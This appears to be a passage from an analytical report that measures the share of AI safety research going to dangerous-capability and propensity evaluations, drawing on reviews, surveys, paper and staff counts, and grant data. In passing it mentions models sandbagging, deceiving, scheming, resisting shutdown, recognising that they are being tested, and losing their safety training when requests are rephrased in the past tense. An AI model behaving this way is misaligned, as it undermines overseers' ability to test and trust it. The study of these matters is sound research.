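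For the entries on deception and sandbagging, the compilers give a different main objection, which is that the test scenarios are artificial and researchers attribute too many human traits to models. On this view, a model that appears to be hiding its abilities may only be playing along with a dramatic scenario the testers wrote. Like the worry about evaluation awareness, this objection is much weaker against tests of capability, such as a biology exam or a programming task.

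The compilers used Dalrymple's list again in 2025, with a result close to that of 2024. They link no orthodox alignment problem to the entries on capability, autonomy or WMD evals, and self-replication is the only dangerous-capability entry with a link to the list. The entries on situational awareness, steganography, deception, scheming, sandbagging and red-teaming are each linked to at least one problem, most often that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors. The section as a whole now counts as safety research, but the parts that the compilers link to alignment are mostly outside dangerous-capability evaluation.

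### How much of the section is dangerous-capability evaluation

The 2025 edition includes 826 works, or 772 without the lists for individual companies, which mostly repeat works found elsewhere in it. Evaluations, counted broadly as the 183 works under "Evals", therefore make up 22% to 24% of the review.

A narrower count takes only the four entries that are mainly about what a model is able to do and that matter for serious harm:

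- capability evals: 34
- autonomy evals: 13
- WMD evals: 6
- self-replication evals: 3

These add up to 56 works, about 7% of the review and less than a third of the section. Red-teaming alone has 57. The section's other 70 works cover deception, scheming, sandbagging, self-knowledge, hidden messages, progress towards AGI and miscellaneous behaviour.

Dangerous-capability evaluations would not have made a massive section on their own. With 56 works, the section would have been slightly smaller than those on theory (65) and multi-agent work (62), though larger than two other top-level sections. That could have been enough to justify a section, but the compilers gave size as their reason, and most of that size comes from red-teaming and tests of behaviour.

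The figure of 56 is uncertain in both directions. It is too high because the capability list counts two works twice, one of them Grey and Segerie's survey of evaluation methods, and includes items that are not tests, such as an announcement of $40 million in research funding, a search engine for very large collections of text, and an essay urging people to automate safety research. Several of the tests measure propensities rather than capabilities, such as whether an agent drifts away from its goal, or what it does when ethics and rewards conflict. The autonomy list also has odd entries, including Project Vend, in which Claude tried to run a small shop.

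The figure is too low if situational awareness counts as a dangerous capability, as it did for Shevlane and colleagues. Adding the entries on situational awareness and steganography, which is also an ability, raises the total to 72, or about 9% of the review. A few relevant studies are in other entries. One, listed under deception, used human subjects to test whether language models could run automated spear-phishing campaigns, which send fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. Even with these additions, dangerous-capability evaluations would make up well under half of the section.

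The 2024 edition gives a rough baseline for measuring growth. It lists at least 27 works under capability and safety evaluations and 21 under red-teaming, or 48 altogether, about a sixth of its roughly 300 links. Judging by their titles, about 19 of the 27 would have fallen under capability, autonomy or WMD evals a year later. The rest are about deception, sabotage, sandbagging or models' self-knowledge.

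| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, autonomy, weapons and self-replication | About 19 | 56 | About 3 times |
| Red-teaming | 21 | 57 | 2.7 times |
| Propensity tests and everything else | About 8 | 70 | About 9 times |
| Links in the whole review | About 300 | About 800 | 2.7 times |

By this count, dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming grew at about the same rate as the review, so their shares of it hardly changed. Evaluations as a whole rose from about a sixth of the review to nearly a quarter, and almost all of that rise came from the third row. The section gained about 135 works: about 37 on dangerous capabilities, 36 on red-teaming and 62 on the rest.

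The ninefold growth is probably exaggerated, because some of the work existed in 2024 under a different heading. For instance, the 2024 red-teaming list included at least three studies of hidden messages or secret collusion between models, and steganography had its own entry by 2025. The general pattern would hold even if a fair number of works were reclassified. If ten works moved from the 2024 red-teaming row to the propensity-test row below it, propensity tests would still have grown almost four times. But red-teaming would then have grown about five times, so how the growth divides between the two rows is less certain than their combined growth.

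The same study can also appear in more than one entry. The compilers allow this because they think of the list as a tree in which people and work can belong to several branches. *Petri*, an auditing tool from Anthropic, is listed under capability evals, more than once under red-teaming, and under Anthropic. A study of shutdown resistance is in both the red-teaming and "other evals" lists. The number of separate works is therefore somewhat smaller than the 183 listings.

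### What a wider search does to the numbers

The compilers searched differently each year, which affects every comparison between editions. The first list contained whatever they had heard of. In 2024 they also went through machine-learning conferences and the preprint server arXiv. They collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They chose entries by "vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them, and spent about an hour on each entry.

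For 2025, the compilers spent twice as long and automated much of the search. They collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts about AI on the forum LessWrong, along with conference pages, other people's reading lists and a year of Twitter. A language model filtered the more than 3,000 resulting links and suggested where each belonged. The compilers then went through the results by hand because the model had systematically missed things.

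The compilers also estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year, but they do not explain the figure or say whether it refers to people or papers. If the number of papers grew by about 20%, a search as thorough as the one in 2024 would have found about 360 links, up from 300. The review has about 800, so most of the increase would come from a more thorough search. For the same reason, the rise from 48 to 183 works on evaluations is poor evidence that researchers produced almost four times as many.

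Shares are more reliable than totals, but a search can distort them too. A biologist's test of whether models can troubleshoot virus experiments might not mention "AI safety" or "alignment" in its abstract, and the search could easily miss it unless its author was one of the 120 researchers. Studies of deception and scheming almost always use such words, so dangerous-capability evaluations would look rarer than they are. Another bias may favor evaluations in general. The compilers admit that they mostly capture work that someone can already write a paper about, and a test with a clear score is easier to publish than a half-formed theory.

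The lists also underrepresent companies' own tests. The compilers note that OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, run to 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. A system card may report dozens of dangerous-capability tests but adds at most one link to the list.

The 2025 compilers say they ignore misuse and evaluations of general capabilities. Yet the section has an entry for WMD evals, whose theory of change mentions misuse, and one for AGI metrics, which are about general capabilities almost by definition. Many works in the red-teaming list are about jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards and are usually a misuse problem. The compilers do not explain these exceptions. Perhaps they found it impractical to separate the tests by motive, since the same organisations often run both kinds.

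Applied strictly, the exclusion would remove the WMD entry and much of the red-teaming list. If the compilers had dropped the exclusion, the section would probably be larger, and dangerous-capability evaluations would have gained the most. The current coverage is uneven. Cyber-offence comes first in Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities but has no entry among the 12, and a test like AISI's Zero Energy could only go under the general heading of capability evals. *CyberSOCEval*, a benchmark for defensive security work, is listed under "other evals".

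The list also contains outright errors. A commenter from AE Studio, which has an entry elsewhere in the 2025 edition, pointed out that the titles of all three works listed for the company were invented, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with an address that was evidently a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The errors remained even though ten friends of the compilers had reviewed a draft and the compilers had asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Nobody in the discussion reported invented titles in the evals section, where the visible faults are repeated and misplaced works. Those faults could change the section's count by a few works, but not by enough to alter the proportions.

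The counts also don't measure quality. In 2024 a commenter told the compilers not to publish the review, because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The compilers disagreed but warned readers that activity is not the same as progress.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It may not be due yet, since the 2025 edition covered work up to 30 November and came out in mid-December. The annual format may also end. In reply to a comment on the 2025 edition, one of the compilers wrote that they were thinking of replacing the annual review with a continuously updated list. They had also warned that the taxonomy was specific to that year and would need adapting, so evals may not keep the same place in the next edition or list.

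## Academic surveys, expert reports and polls of researchers

The yearly lists come from a few people who are not specialists in most of what they cover. Since 2023, larger groups of academics, officials and company staff have also surveyed AI safety. Their documents all include tests of dangerous capabilities, but differ in whether they classify them under alignment, governance or risk management.

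### Evaluation as part of alignment

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) make the broadest claim for evaluation in *AI Alignment*, a survey led from Peking University. They define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and divide work on it by where it fits in a repeating cycle.

Forward alignment covers training. It includes learning from feedback, for example by rewarding the kind of chatbot answers people prefer when they compare several, and learning under distribution shift, which aims to preserve good behaviour when a system meets situations unlike those in its training. Backward alignment checks and constrains the trained system through assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about whether the system is aligned, and governance means the rules that governments, companies and others set for developing and using it. Safety evaluations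 are part of assurance, along with red-teaming, interpretability and checks on whether a system complies with human values.

Evaluation counts as alignment in this scheme because its results feed back into training. Developers begin with alignment requirements, which specify the properties they want and how to measure them. They train a system to meet the requirements, evaluate and monitor it, revise the requirements based on the results, and train again. If tests showed that a model flattered its users, for example, developers could add a requirement against flattery before the next round of training. Ji and colleagues want evaluation at every stage, from before training to after deployment, and cite Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper in support.

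The cycle suits propensity evaluations better than dangerous-capability evaluations. Ji and colleagues write that alignment concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities, and that dangerous capabilities "may not necessarily be misaligned in themselves". A model that helps a terrorist grow a virus may be doing what its user intends. A test that reveals this ability can still change the requirements, since developers may then train the model to refuse. But they may also restrict access to the model or guard it against theft, neither of which changes its objectives.

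The scheme can include such responses only because it counts governance, including international regulation, as part of alignment. A definition that broad was likely to cover evaluations too. Leech, who called evaluations "safety but not alignment" in the same year, used a narrower definition, so the two classifications conflict less than they seem to.

### Evaluation as a tool of governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) places much of the same work in another field, technical governance. This field can show where governments need to intervene, help them choose between policies, or give them ways to enforce a rule.

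*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* arranges the field in a grid. One side lists six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalization (turning principles and laws into technical requirements) and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem. The other side lists four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Model evaluations fall in the cell for assessment of models and algorithms. The neighbouring cells in the same row cover identifying which computer chips are suited to training AI and measuring a deployed system's effects on society.

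Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical governance from safety and alignment research because "it is not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". The word "directly" is compatible with evaluations contributing to safety indirectly, and the 2024 shallow review likewise described them as a useful input to safety work. Reuel and colleagues accept that the fields overlap in places, and they include methods that improve safety quite directly where these also support governance. Their security row, for example, includes machine unlearning, which can remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

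The case for making evaluations a category is strong because governments began to require them before anyone knew how to do them well. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Reuel and colleagues found little technical clarity about how to do this reliably, and they found that no evaluations existed for some risks.

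Testers cannot try every possible input, so it is hard to know how much testing is enough. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. That allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of 20 tokens each, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Testers therefore search where they expect trouble, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave.

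Researchers can also check an evaluation by building a model organism, a small model with a known property, and seeing whether the evaluation detects that property. Reuel and colleagues think this would probably not help with properties that only the most capable models have, which is a serious limitation for dangerous-capability evaluations.

These problems arise whatever the purpose of a test, so research on them could fit either scheme.

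### Evaluation as a step in managing risk

The main international documents mostly avoid choosing between alignment and governance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out the conclusions of an April 2025 meeting with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control, which roughly mean measuring a system's risks, building the system to be safe, and watching it and intervening once it is in use. "Dangerous capability and propensity assessment" is one of seven subsections under risk assessment.

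Under this arrangement, evaluations count as safety research but not as alignment research. Song and colleagues discuss alignment under the heading of development, and say that in practice alignment means ensuring that an AI behaves as intended. They exclude policy research, so they must regard evaluations as technical work even when the results are used for policy.

They also consider which evaluation research rivals could share. A company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system has reason to warn others so they can prepare. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive, because they might help attackers as well as testers.

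After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also moved dangerous-capability assessment down a level, making it one of five topics under "System Evaluations", along with benchmarks, auditing methods, evaluation awareness and estimates of worst-case risk.

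Dangerous-capability evaluations appear to have become more important in the text of the 2026 edition, although comparing only the tables of contents might give the opposite impression. Bengio and colleagues call capability evaluations "almost ubiquitous", though very uneven in rigour, and write that improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. Their priorities include harder tests of models' offensive abilities for cybersecurity and, for biological security, studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

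The 2026 edition may support propensity evaluations slightly less than the 2025 edition did. The 2025 edition calls assessing a system's propensities "necessary" for judging how likely its capabilities are to cause harm, while the 2026 edition calls it "also useful". The change may only be editorial, but researchers had a new reason to doubt these evaluations. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

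Consensus documents like these are good evidence of which terms the field accepts. A committee drafts the text, participants comment on it, and the editors try to keep the points of broad agreement. The 2026 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of government institutes in the UK, Japan and South Korea. If two documents produced this way use the term "dangerous capability", people from rival companies and countries presumably find it usable.

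The documents are much weaker evidence of how much work anyone is doing. A list of priorities shows what its contributors want more of, so a subject with a prominent heading may be a neglected one. The 2025 edition had a subsection on metrology, the science of measurement, at the same level as the one on dangerous-capability assessment, although Song and colleagues wrote that researchers had only recently begun to study metrology in connection with AI risk. The 2026 edition has no subsection on metrology.

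The documents share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper on technical governance, helped to plan both editions of the Consensus, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate series for policymakers. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of the organisation Concordia AI co-wrote the alignment survey and contributed to both editions of the Consensus.

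Between them, these three people have put their names to schemes that class evaluation as alignment, as technical governance and as risk assessment. Reuel and colleagues warn that most of their co-authors may not endorse everything in the paper. Even so, the schemes seem more likely to differ because each group chose categories to suit its document than because its members kept changing their minds about what an evaluation is.

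*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is also organised around risk. Governments started the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the report summarises evidence without recommending policies. It lists evaluations under risk management practices, the steps an organisation takes to identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The same section covers audits, safety cases and methods from other industries, such as "bowtie" diagrams that show where controls could prevent an accident or limit its damage. Methods that change a model's behaviour, such as training it to resist attacks, are in a separate section on technical safeguards.

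The first edition, from January 2025, apparently made a similar separation, since Song and colleagues link their sections on risk assessment and development to different chapters of it.

### The evaluation gap

The 2026 safety report also discusses the limits of evaluations at some length. It focuses mainly on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap": performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

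A test may not measure the ability it is named for. On a multiple-choice test, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, without having that ability. Even an accurate measurement may not predict how a model behaves in use. Researchers who trained language models to sound warm or empathetic found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable ones. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model will fail. For example, some models' safety training stopped working when researchers rephrased harmful requests in the past tense.

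These examples are mostly about reliability and safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, the gap can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. Such a score would overstate the danger if an attacker's main obstacle were obtaining materials, and according to the safety report, it is difficult to tell how much such barriers still matter. Uplift studies address this more directly by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the model's help.

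A test can also understate the danger for reasons besides sandbagging or evaluation awareness. A red team with limited access or resources may miss faults that a determined attacker would find. Some abilities are hard to test safely, since testers might have to ask a model to do part of the work of developing a weapon. The safety report therefore warns that a failure to identify risks does not mean that the risks are low.

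Testers can reduce this bias. The 2026 Consensus mentions evaluating versions of a model that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, giving models access to tools, and making small changes to their internal workings. AISI did something similar when it switched off safeguards for Zero Energy. These methods raise the lower bound on what a model can do but do not supply an upper bound. Bengio and colleagues write that no established method can estimate worst-case risks with high confidence.

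The lack of an upper bound is a problem for developers, who often want a test to rule out a danger. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### How researchers rank evaluations

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) tried to rank evaluations against other kinds of research, which none of these other surveys and reports does. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 (about 10%) took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits.

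The survey divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories. O'Brien and colleagues drew particularly on Anwar and colleagues' 2024 overview of the technical challenges in making large language models safe, then revised the list after consulting about 15 experts. They left out governance and policy research, so here too evaluations count as technical work.

Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated areas within them from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") on two statements:

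- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the six highest-scoring areas and one lower-ranked area that many people rated, with the number of raters in brackets.

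| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
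| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but a stricter definition would include only three or four. The tests for weapons and cyber abilities clearly qualify, as does the ninth-ranked area, quantifying cyber threats from advanced models. The search for hidden capabilities qualifies at least in part. The third-ranked area mixes capability with propensity, and another of the six seems to be about measuring how multiple AI agents interact, which need not involve a dangerous capability.

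A small change in the responses could also change the exact ranks. Only three people rated the second-ranked area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree" on its importance, its score would have dropped to 17.3 and its rank to about 14th. Each respondent rated only a few areas, and the researchers ranked the areas by their average scores, so a difference between two areas may only mean that one group of raters was more generous.

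Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important publications in each area, and 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This bias could raise the scores of every area, so it does not necessarily explain why evaluations scored better than most.

The definition of tractability probably explains some of the high ranking of evaluations. Two years and $10 million could be enough to develop a good set of tests, but would do little to secure a company's entire supply chain. On importance alone, evaluations would still rank near the top, but more of the other topics would rank alongside them. Understanding how language models reason scored 5.00 for importance, and controlling access to models scored 4.75, the same as evaluating deception and related behaviour.

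Capability evaluations could rank high in this survey even if the shallow reviews are right that they help with none of the orthodox alignment problems, because the survey asked about severe harm from AI in general, including from misuse.

More respondents rated the sixth and 14th areas than any others, so the results for these are more reliable. Both areas are largely about making evaluations more trustworthy, and opinions varied less on evaluation methods than on almost any other area. Respondents suggested borrowing validity checks from experimental psychology and building better automation tools. One worried that testers may be able to find hidden abilities they already suspect, but will have much more trouble finding those nobody has thought of.

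## Counts of papers, people and money

O'Brien and colleagues' survey shows what researchers think deserves more money. Other people have counted the field's papers, staff and grants. Evaluations make up 9%, 11%, 17% or 68% of the total, depending on the count. Some of that spread reflects real differences between papers, staff and grants, but a lot of it comes from decisions about what to call an evaluation.

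### Clusters in the literature

Reviewers tend to start with the previous year's headings. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues instead used an algorithm to find the categories. They collected alignment research from several media and sorted it with k-means clustering. This method treats each text as a point, with similar texts close together, and divides the points into a fixed number of groups so that each point belongs to the group with the nearest centre. The researchers then name the groups.

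Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, about basic concepts and theory
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- AI governance
- value alignment, about learning human preferences and stopping AI systems from acting against them

None of the five clusters corresponds to evaluations. The algorithm did not sort papers under existing headings, so habit can't explain the absence. But Kirchner and colleagues admitted that their choice of the number of clusters was partly subjective, and with only five, a topic has to be large or very distinctive to get its own. A test of a language model's truthfulness would probably have been grouped with other papers on language models, and a study of AI-written propaganda with papers on governance. The result is good evidence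 that evaluations were not one of the main divisions of the literature by mid-2022, but people may still have been doing them.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a more recent automated analysis, has a similar limitation. It divides 497 alignment papers into 206 purely technical ones and 291 sociotechnical ones, which also deal with people and institutions. Its topic-finding program groups abstracts by shared words and assigns each abstract one dominant topic, and the researchers again set the number of topics in advance. The split between technical and sociotechnical papers does not show what share of them concern evaluations, which could fall on either side.

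### Papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted papers by hand for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to find research on "safe AI development", meaning technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They ended up with 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

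| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

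The last two categories contain no papers because the researchers also listed approaches they knew from academia and civil society. Evaluations come fourth, with fewer than a third as many papers as human feedback (training models with people's judgements of their answers).

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on the companies' websites and searched arXiv for those with certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They read each title and abstract, assigned the paper to the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices. They corrected the study once, because a bug in their code had excluded some relevant papers from the first version.

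A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work complained that the data had missed about half of it and mislabelled two other papers as interpretability. The researchers replied that the reader had seen the language model's provisional labels. Their final list put one of the two papers under safety by design and the other under human feedback. They accepted that papers were missing, since neither of their searches had found them, but declined to add them because this would have treated the companies inconsistently. The reader also thought that the human feedback category was very broad and included almost any paper that mentioned alignment and dealt with adjusting a trained model.

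Adding the missing interpretability papers would not change the evaluation share much. Ten of them would lower it from 11% to 10%. But the same search could also have missed evaluation papers, which would matter more in such a small sample. Adding five would raise the share to 16%.

The boundaries between categories matter about as much. In their summary, Delaney and colleagues describe safety evaluations as tests for dangerous capabilities, but their longer definition, which follows Shevlane and colleagues, also includes tests of a model's propensity to do harm. Yet they put a study that measures whether models seek power under power-seeking tendencies, and one that creates a deceptive model for testing safety methods under model organisms. Adding all the papers on power-seeking, honesty and model organisms to the evaluations would bring the total to 16, or 20%, but that is an upper limit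 because some of those papers propose remedies or discuss theory. The number of papers on dangerous capabilities alone could be lower than nine.

Papers are an incomplete measure of what companies do, so Delaney and colleagues also considered companies' incentives. Evaluations help a company's reputation if they show that its models are safe, and regulators increasingly require them. Evaluations may also be commercially useful, because testers often make a model better at the task they are testing and may learn how to make models more capable in general. These incentives suggest that companies will keep doing evaluations without outside funding.

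Companies have a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Paying an outside evaluator only partly solves this problem, since companies may prefer evaluators whose tests are easier. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought that governments and philanthropists might need to support evaluations however much companies spent on them. Unusually, a high count here would not show that the subject was getting enough attention, because it matters who does the testing.

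### Papers from companies and universities

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of them, about an eighth, as research on safety and reliability. One of their eight subcategories is "testing and evaluation".

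The paper finds that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Its charts show the size of the testing and evaluation category by institution and year, but it doesn't give an overall percentage. All eight subcategories together make up an eighth of the sample, so testing and evaluation must be a smaller share of generative AI research than that.

Their category is also quite different from dangerous-capability evaluation. It covers testing, benchmarking and auditing of models' "capabilities, risks, behaviors, and flaws", along with work to make models robust to minor changes. Delaney and colleagues had counted robustness separately, and found slightly more papers on it than on evaluations. On the other hand, Strauss and colleagues assign several subjects that Shevlane and colleagues would test for to other categories:

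- deception and power-seeking to alignment
- persuasion, and the use of models for phishing or ransomware, to post-deployment risks
- the autonomy of AI agents to multi-agent and agentic safety
- attacks on models, and malicious use of them, to privacy and security

Each paper could have only one of the eight categories, but a paper testing whether a model could run a phishing campaign would fit at least three.

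The researchers first kept papers that contained at least one of a long list of words, such as "safety", "testing" or "control", which removed about half of the sample. A language model then judged from the title and abstract whether each remaining paper was really about safety and reliability, and about two-thirds were dropped. The researchers name o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini as the classifier in different passages of their paper, so it is not clear which model did what. Another researcher could reproduce the keyword search exactly, but might get a different result from the model's classification.

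Strauss and colleagues asked o3 and Claude 3.7 what share of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantially with AI systems already in use. The models' answers differed, ranging from about 15% to 35%, and both left a large share of the papers unclassified. Claude put most of its unclassified papers in the pre-deployment group only when the researchers pressed it.

*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project summary that Strauss published, puts 96% of companies' "safety" output in pre-deployment work such as alignment, benchmarking and interpretability. That percentage seems to be calculated from the wrong total, which makes it unreliable as an upper limit on evaluations. In the full paper, the remaining 4% are 67 company papers on subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, out of 1,527 company papers on all areas of generative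 AI. (Both counts credit each institution only for its share of a paper's authorship.) Only 255 of the 1,527 are about safety and reliability. If all 67 were among those 255, they would make up 26% of the companies' safety research. The true figure is probably lower, since the researchers found the 67 with a keyword search that also picked up papers unrelated to safety, but it could be well above 4%.

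Strauss and colleagues call all 1,178 papers "AI governance research", including those on interpretability and on training models to follow instructions. Delaney and colleagues had excluded technical governance from their study, treating it as a separate field. The same evaluation paper could therefore count as safety research in one study and governance research in the other. The journal version of the Strauss study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), has the same numbers of papers, but its abstract calls them papers on "AI risk and reliability".

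Neither study counts system cards. Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded them, and Delaney and colleagues counted only what companies published as papers. Like the shallow reviews, both studies therefore probably understate how much companies test for dangerous capabilities.

### Staff

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people. The technical half of the data lists 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) between them. Three are listed under "Evals": METR with 31 FTEs, Apollo Research with 19, and AISI with 50. Together they have 100 FTEs, about 17% of the active total.

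The active organisations in McAleese's table add up to about 190 FTEs for miscellaneous research, 122 for interpretability, 100 for evaluations and 82 for language-model safety. Evaluations therefore have more staff than language-model safety, although McAleese names miscellaneous research, language-model safety and interpretability as the three largest categories by both organisations and staff. Evaluations have far fewer organisations than language-model safety, so a ranking by organisations makes them look minor.

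Half of the evaluation staff work at AISI. Excluding it from both the category and the total leaves 50 of 554 FTEs, or 9%. One could exclude AISI because it is a government body, because it also works on other subjects, such as safety cases, and because McAleese also lists it under governance, in the non-technical half of the data, with another 25 FTEs. But its testers do much the same work as METR's, so removing them because of their employer would be odd if the aim is to measure evaluation work.

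The count can be arbitrary in how it separates technical from governance staff. It lists CAISI's 10 FTEs only in the non-technical table, under governance, but classes most of the British institute's staff as technical safety researchers, even though the two institutes have tested a model together.

| What to count | Evaluation FTEs | All FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations, as McAleese lists them | 100 | 604 | 17% |
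| The same, without AISI | 50 | 554 | 9% |
| Technical and non-technical organisations | 100 | 1,093 | 9% |
| The same, with AISI's governance staff and CAISI added to evaluations | 135 | 1,093 | 12% |

The table also leaves out every evaluation team at an AI company, because each organisation gets only one category in the technical data. McAleese puts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety and Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research. All three companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a quarter of these 85 people worked on evaluations, the share would rise from 17% to 20%.

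McAleese's evaluations count also leaves out smaller organisations. Palisade is listed under AI security and Epoch under forecasting, though the shallow reviews had named both under capability evaluations. Assigning each organisation to one category simplifies the arithmetic and prevents double counting, but it favours specialists. METR's whole staff counts towards evaluations, while a company with a larger evaluation team could add nothing to the total.

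The company figures may be too low. Commenters were surprised by how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40. McAleese said the figures were guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and covered only full-time safety teams. Including people who sometimes work on safety could raise the total a lot. Leaving them out probably affects the count for evaluations more than for most subjects, since testing a new model before release is often a temporary job for people with other duties.

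McAleese estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, close to the 2025 shallow review's figure. But the data can't be used to measure how fast evaluations grew, because McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since its founding. DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. METR, Apollo and AISI are all listed as founded in 2023, so the count of evaluations staff rises from zero to 100 that year and then stays flat. Beth Barnes's project at ARC, which became METR, isn't counted in 2022.

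The total of 100 matches the shallow reviews, which estimated that "100 or more" people worked on capability evaluations in both 2024 and 2025. But the agreement isn't very strong evidence, because the 2025 review names the same three organisations and both estimates are informed guesses about who works there.

### Philanthropic money

Evaluations look far more important in the grants of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post based on a few hours' work with the funder's grant database, finds $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarking.

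This share is high partly because other funding fell. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants outside evaluations had dropped by about 80% since 2022. If the remaining $9 million in 2024 was a fifth of the earlier amount, other technical research used to receive about $45 million a year. If it had received that much in 2024, the same $19 million for evaluations would have been only 30% of the total.

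Open Philanthropy may not have intended such an imbalance. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the organisation's grantmaking in this field, and that it had difficulty hiring technical ones. Favaloro added that when they looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. With so few grantmakers, one organised programme could dominate a year's grants.

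Open Philanthropy ran such a programme. In November 2023 it asked for proposals for benchmarks to test AI agents (systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision) on realistic tasks. It did not limit the call to dangerous capabilities, and at least one grant went to a benchmark for software engineering. A critic objected that some of the money had gone to professors who were developing agents, and so might speed up AI progress. Such grants count as evaluations in the 68%, although testing whether a model can fix software faults is at most an indirect test for serious harm.

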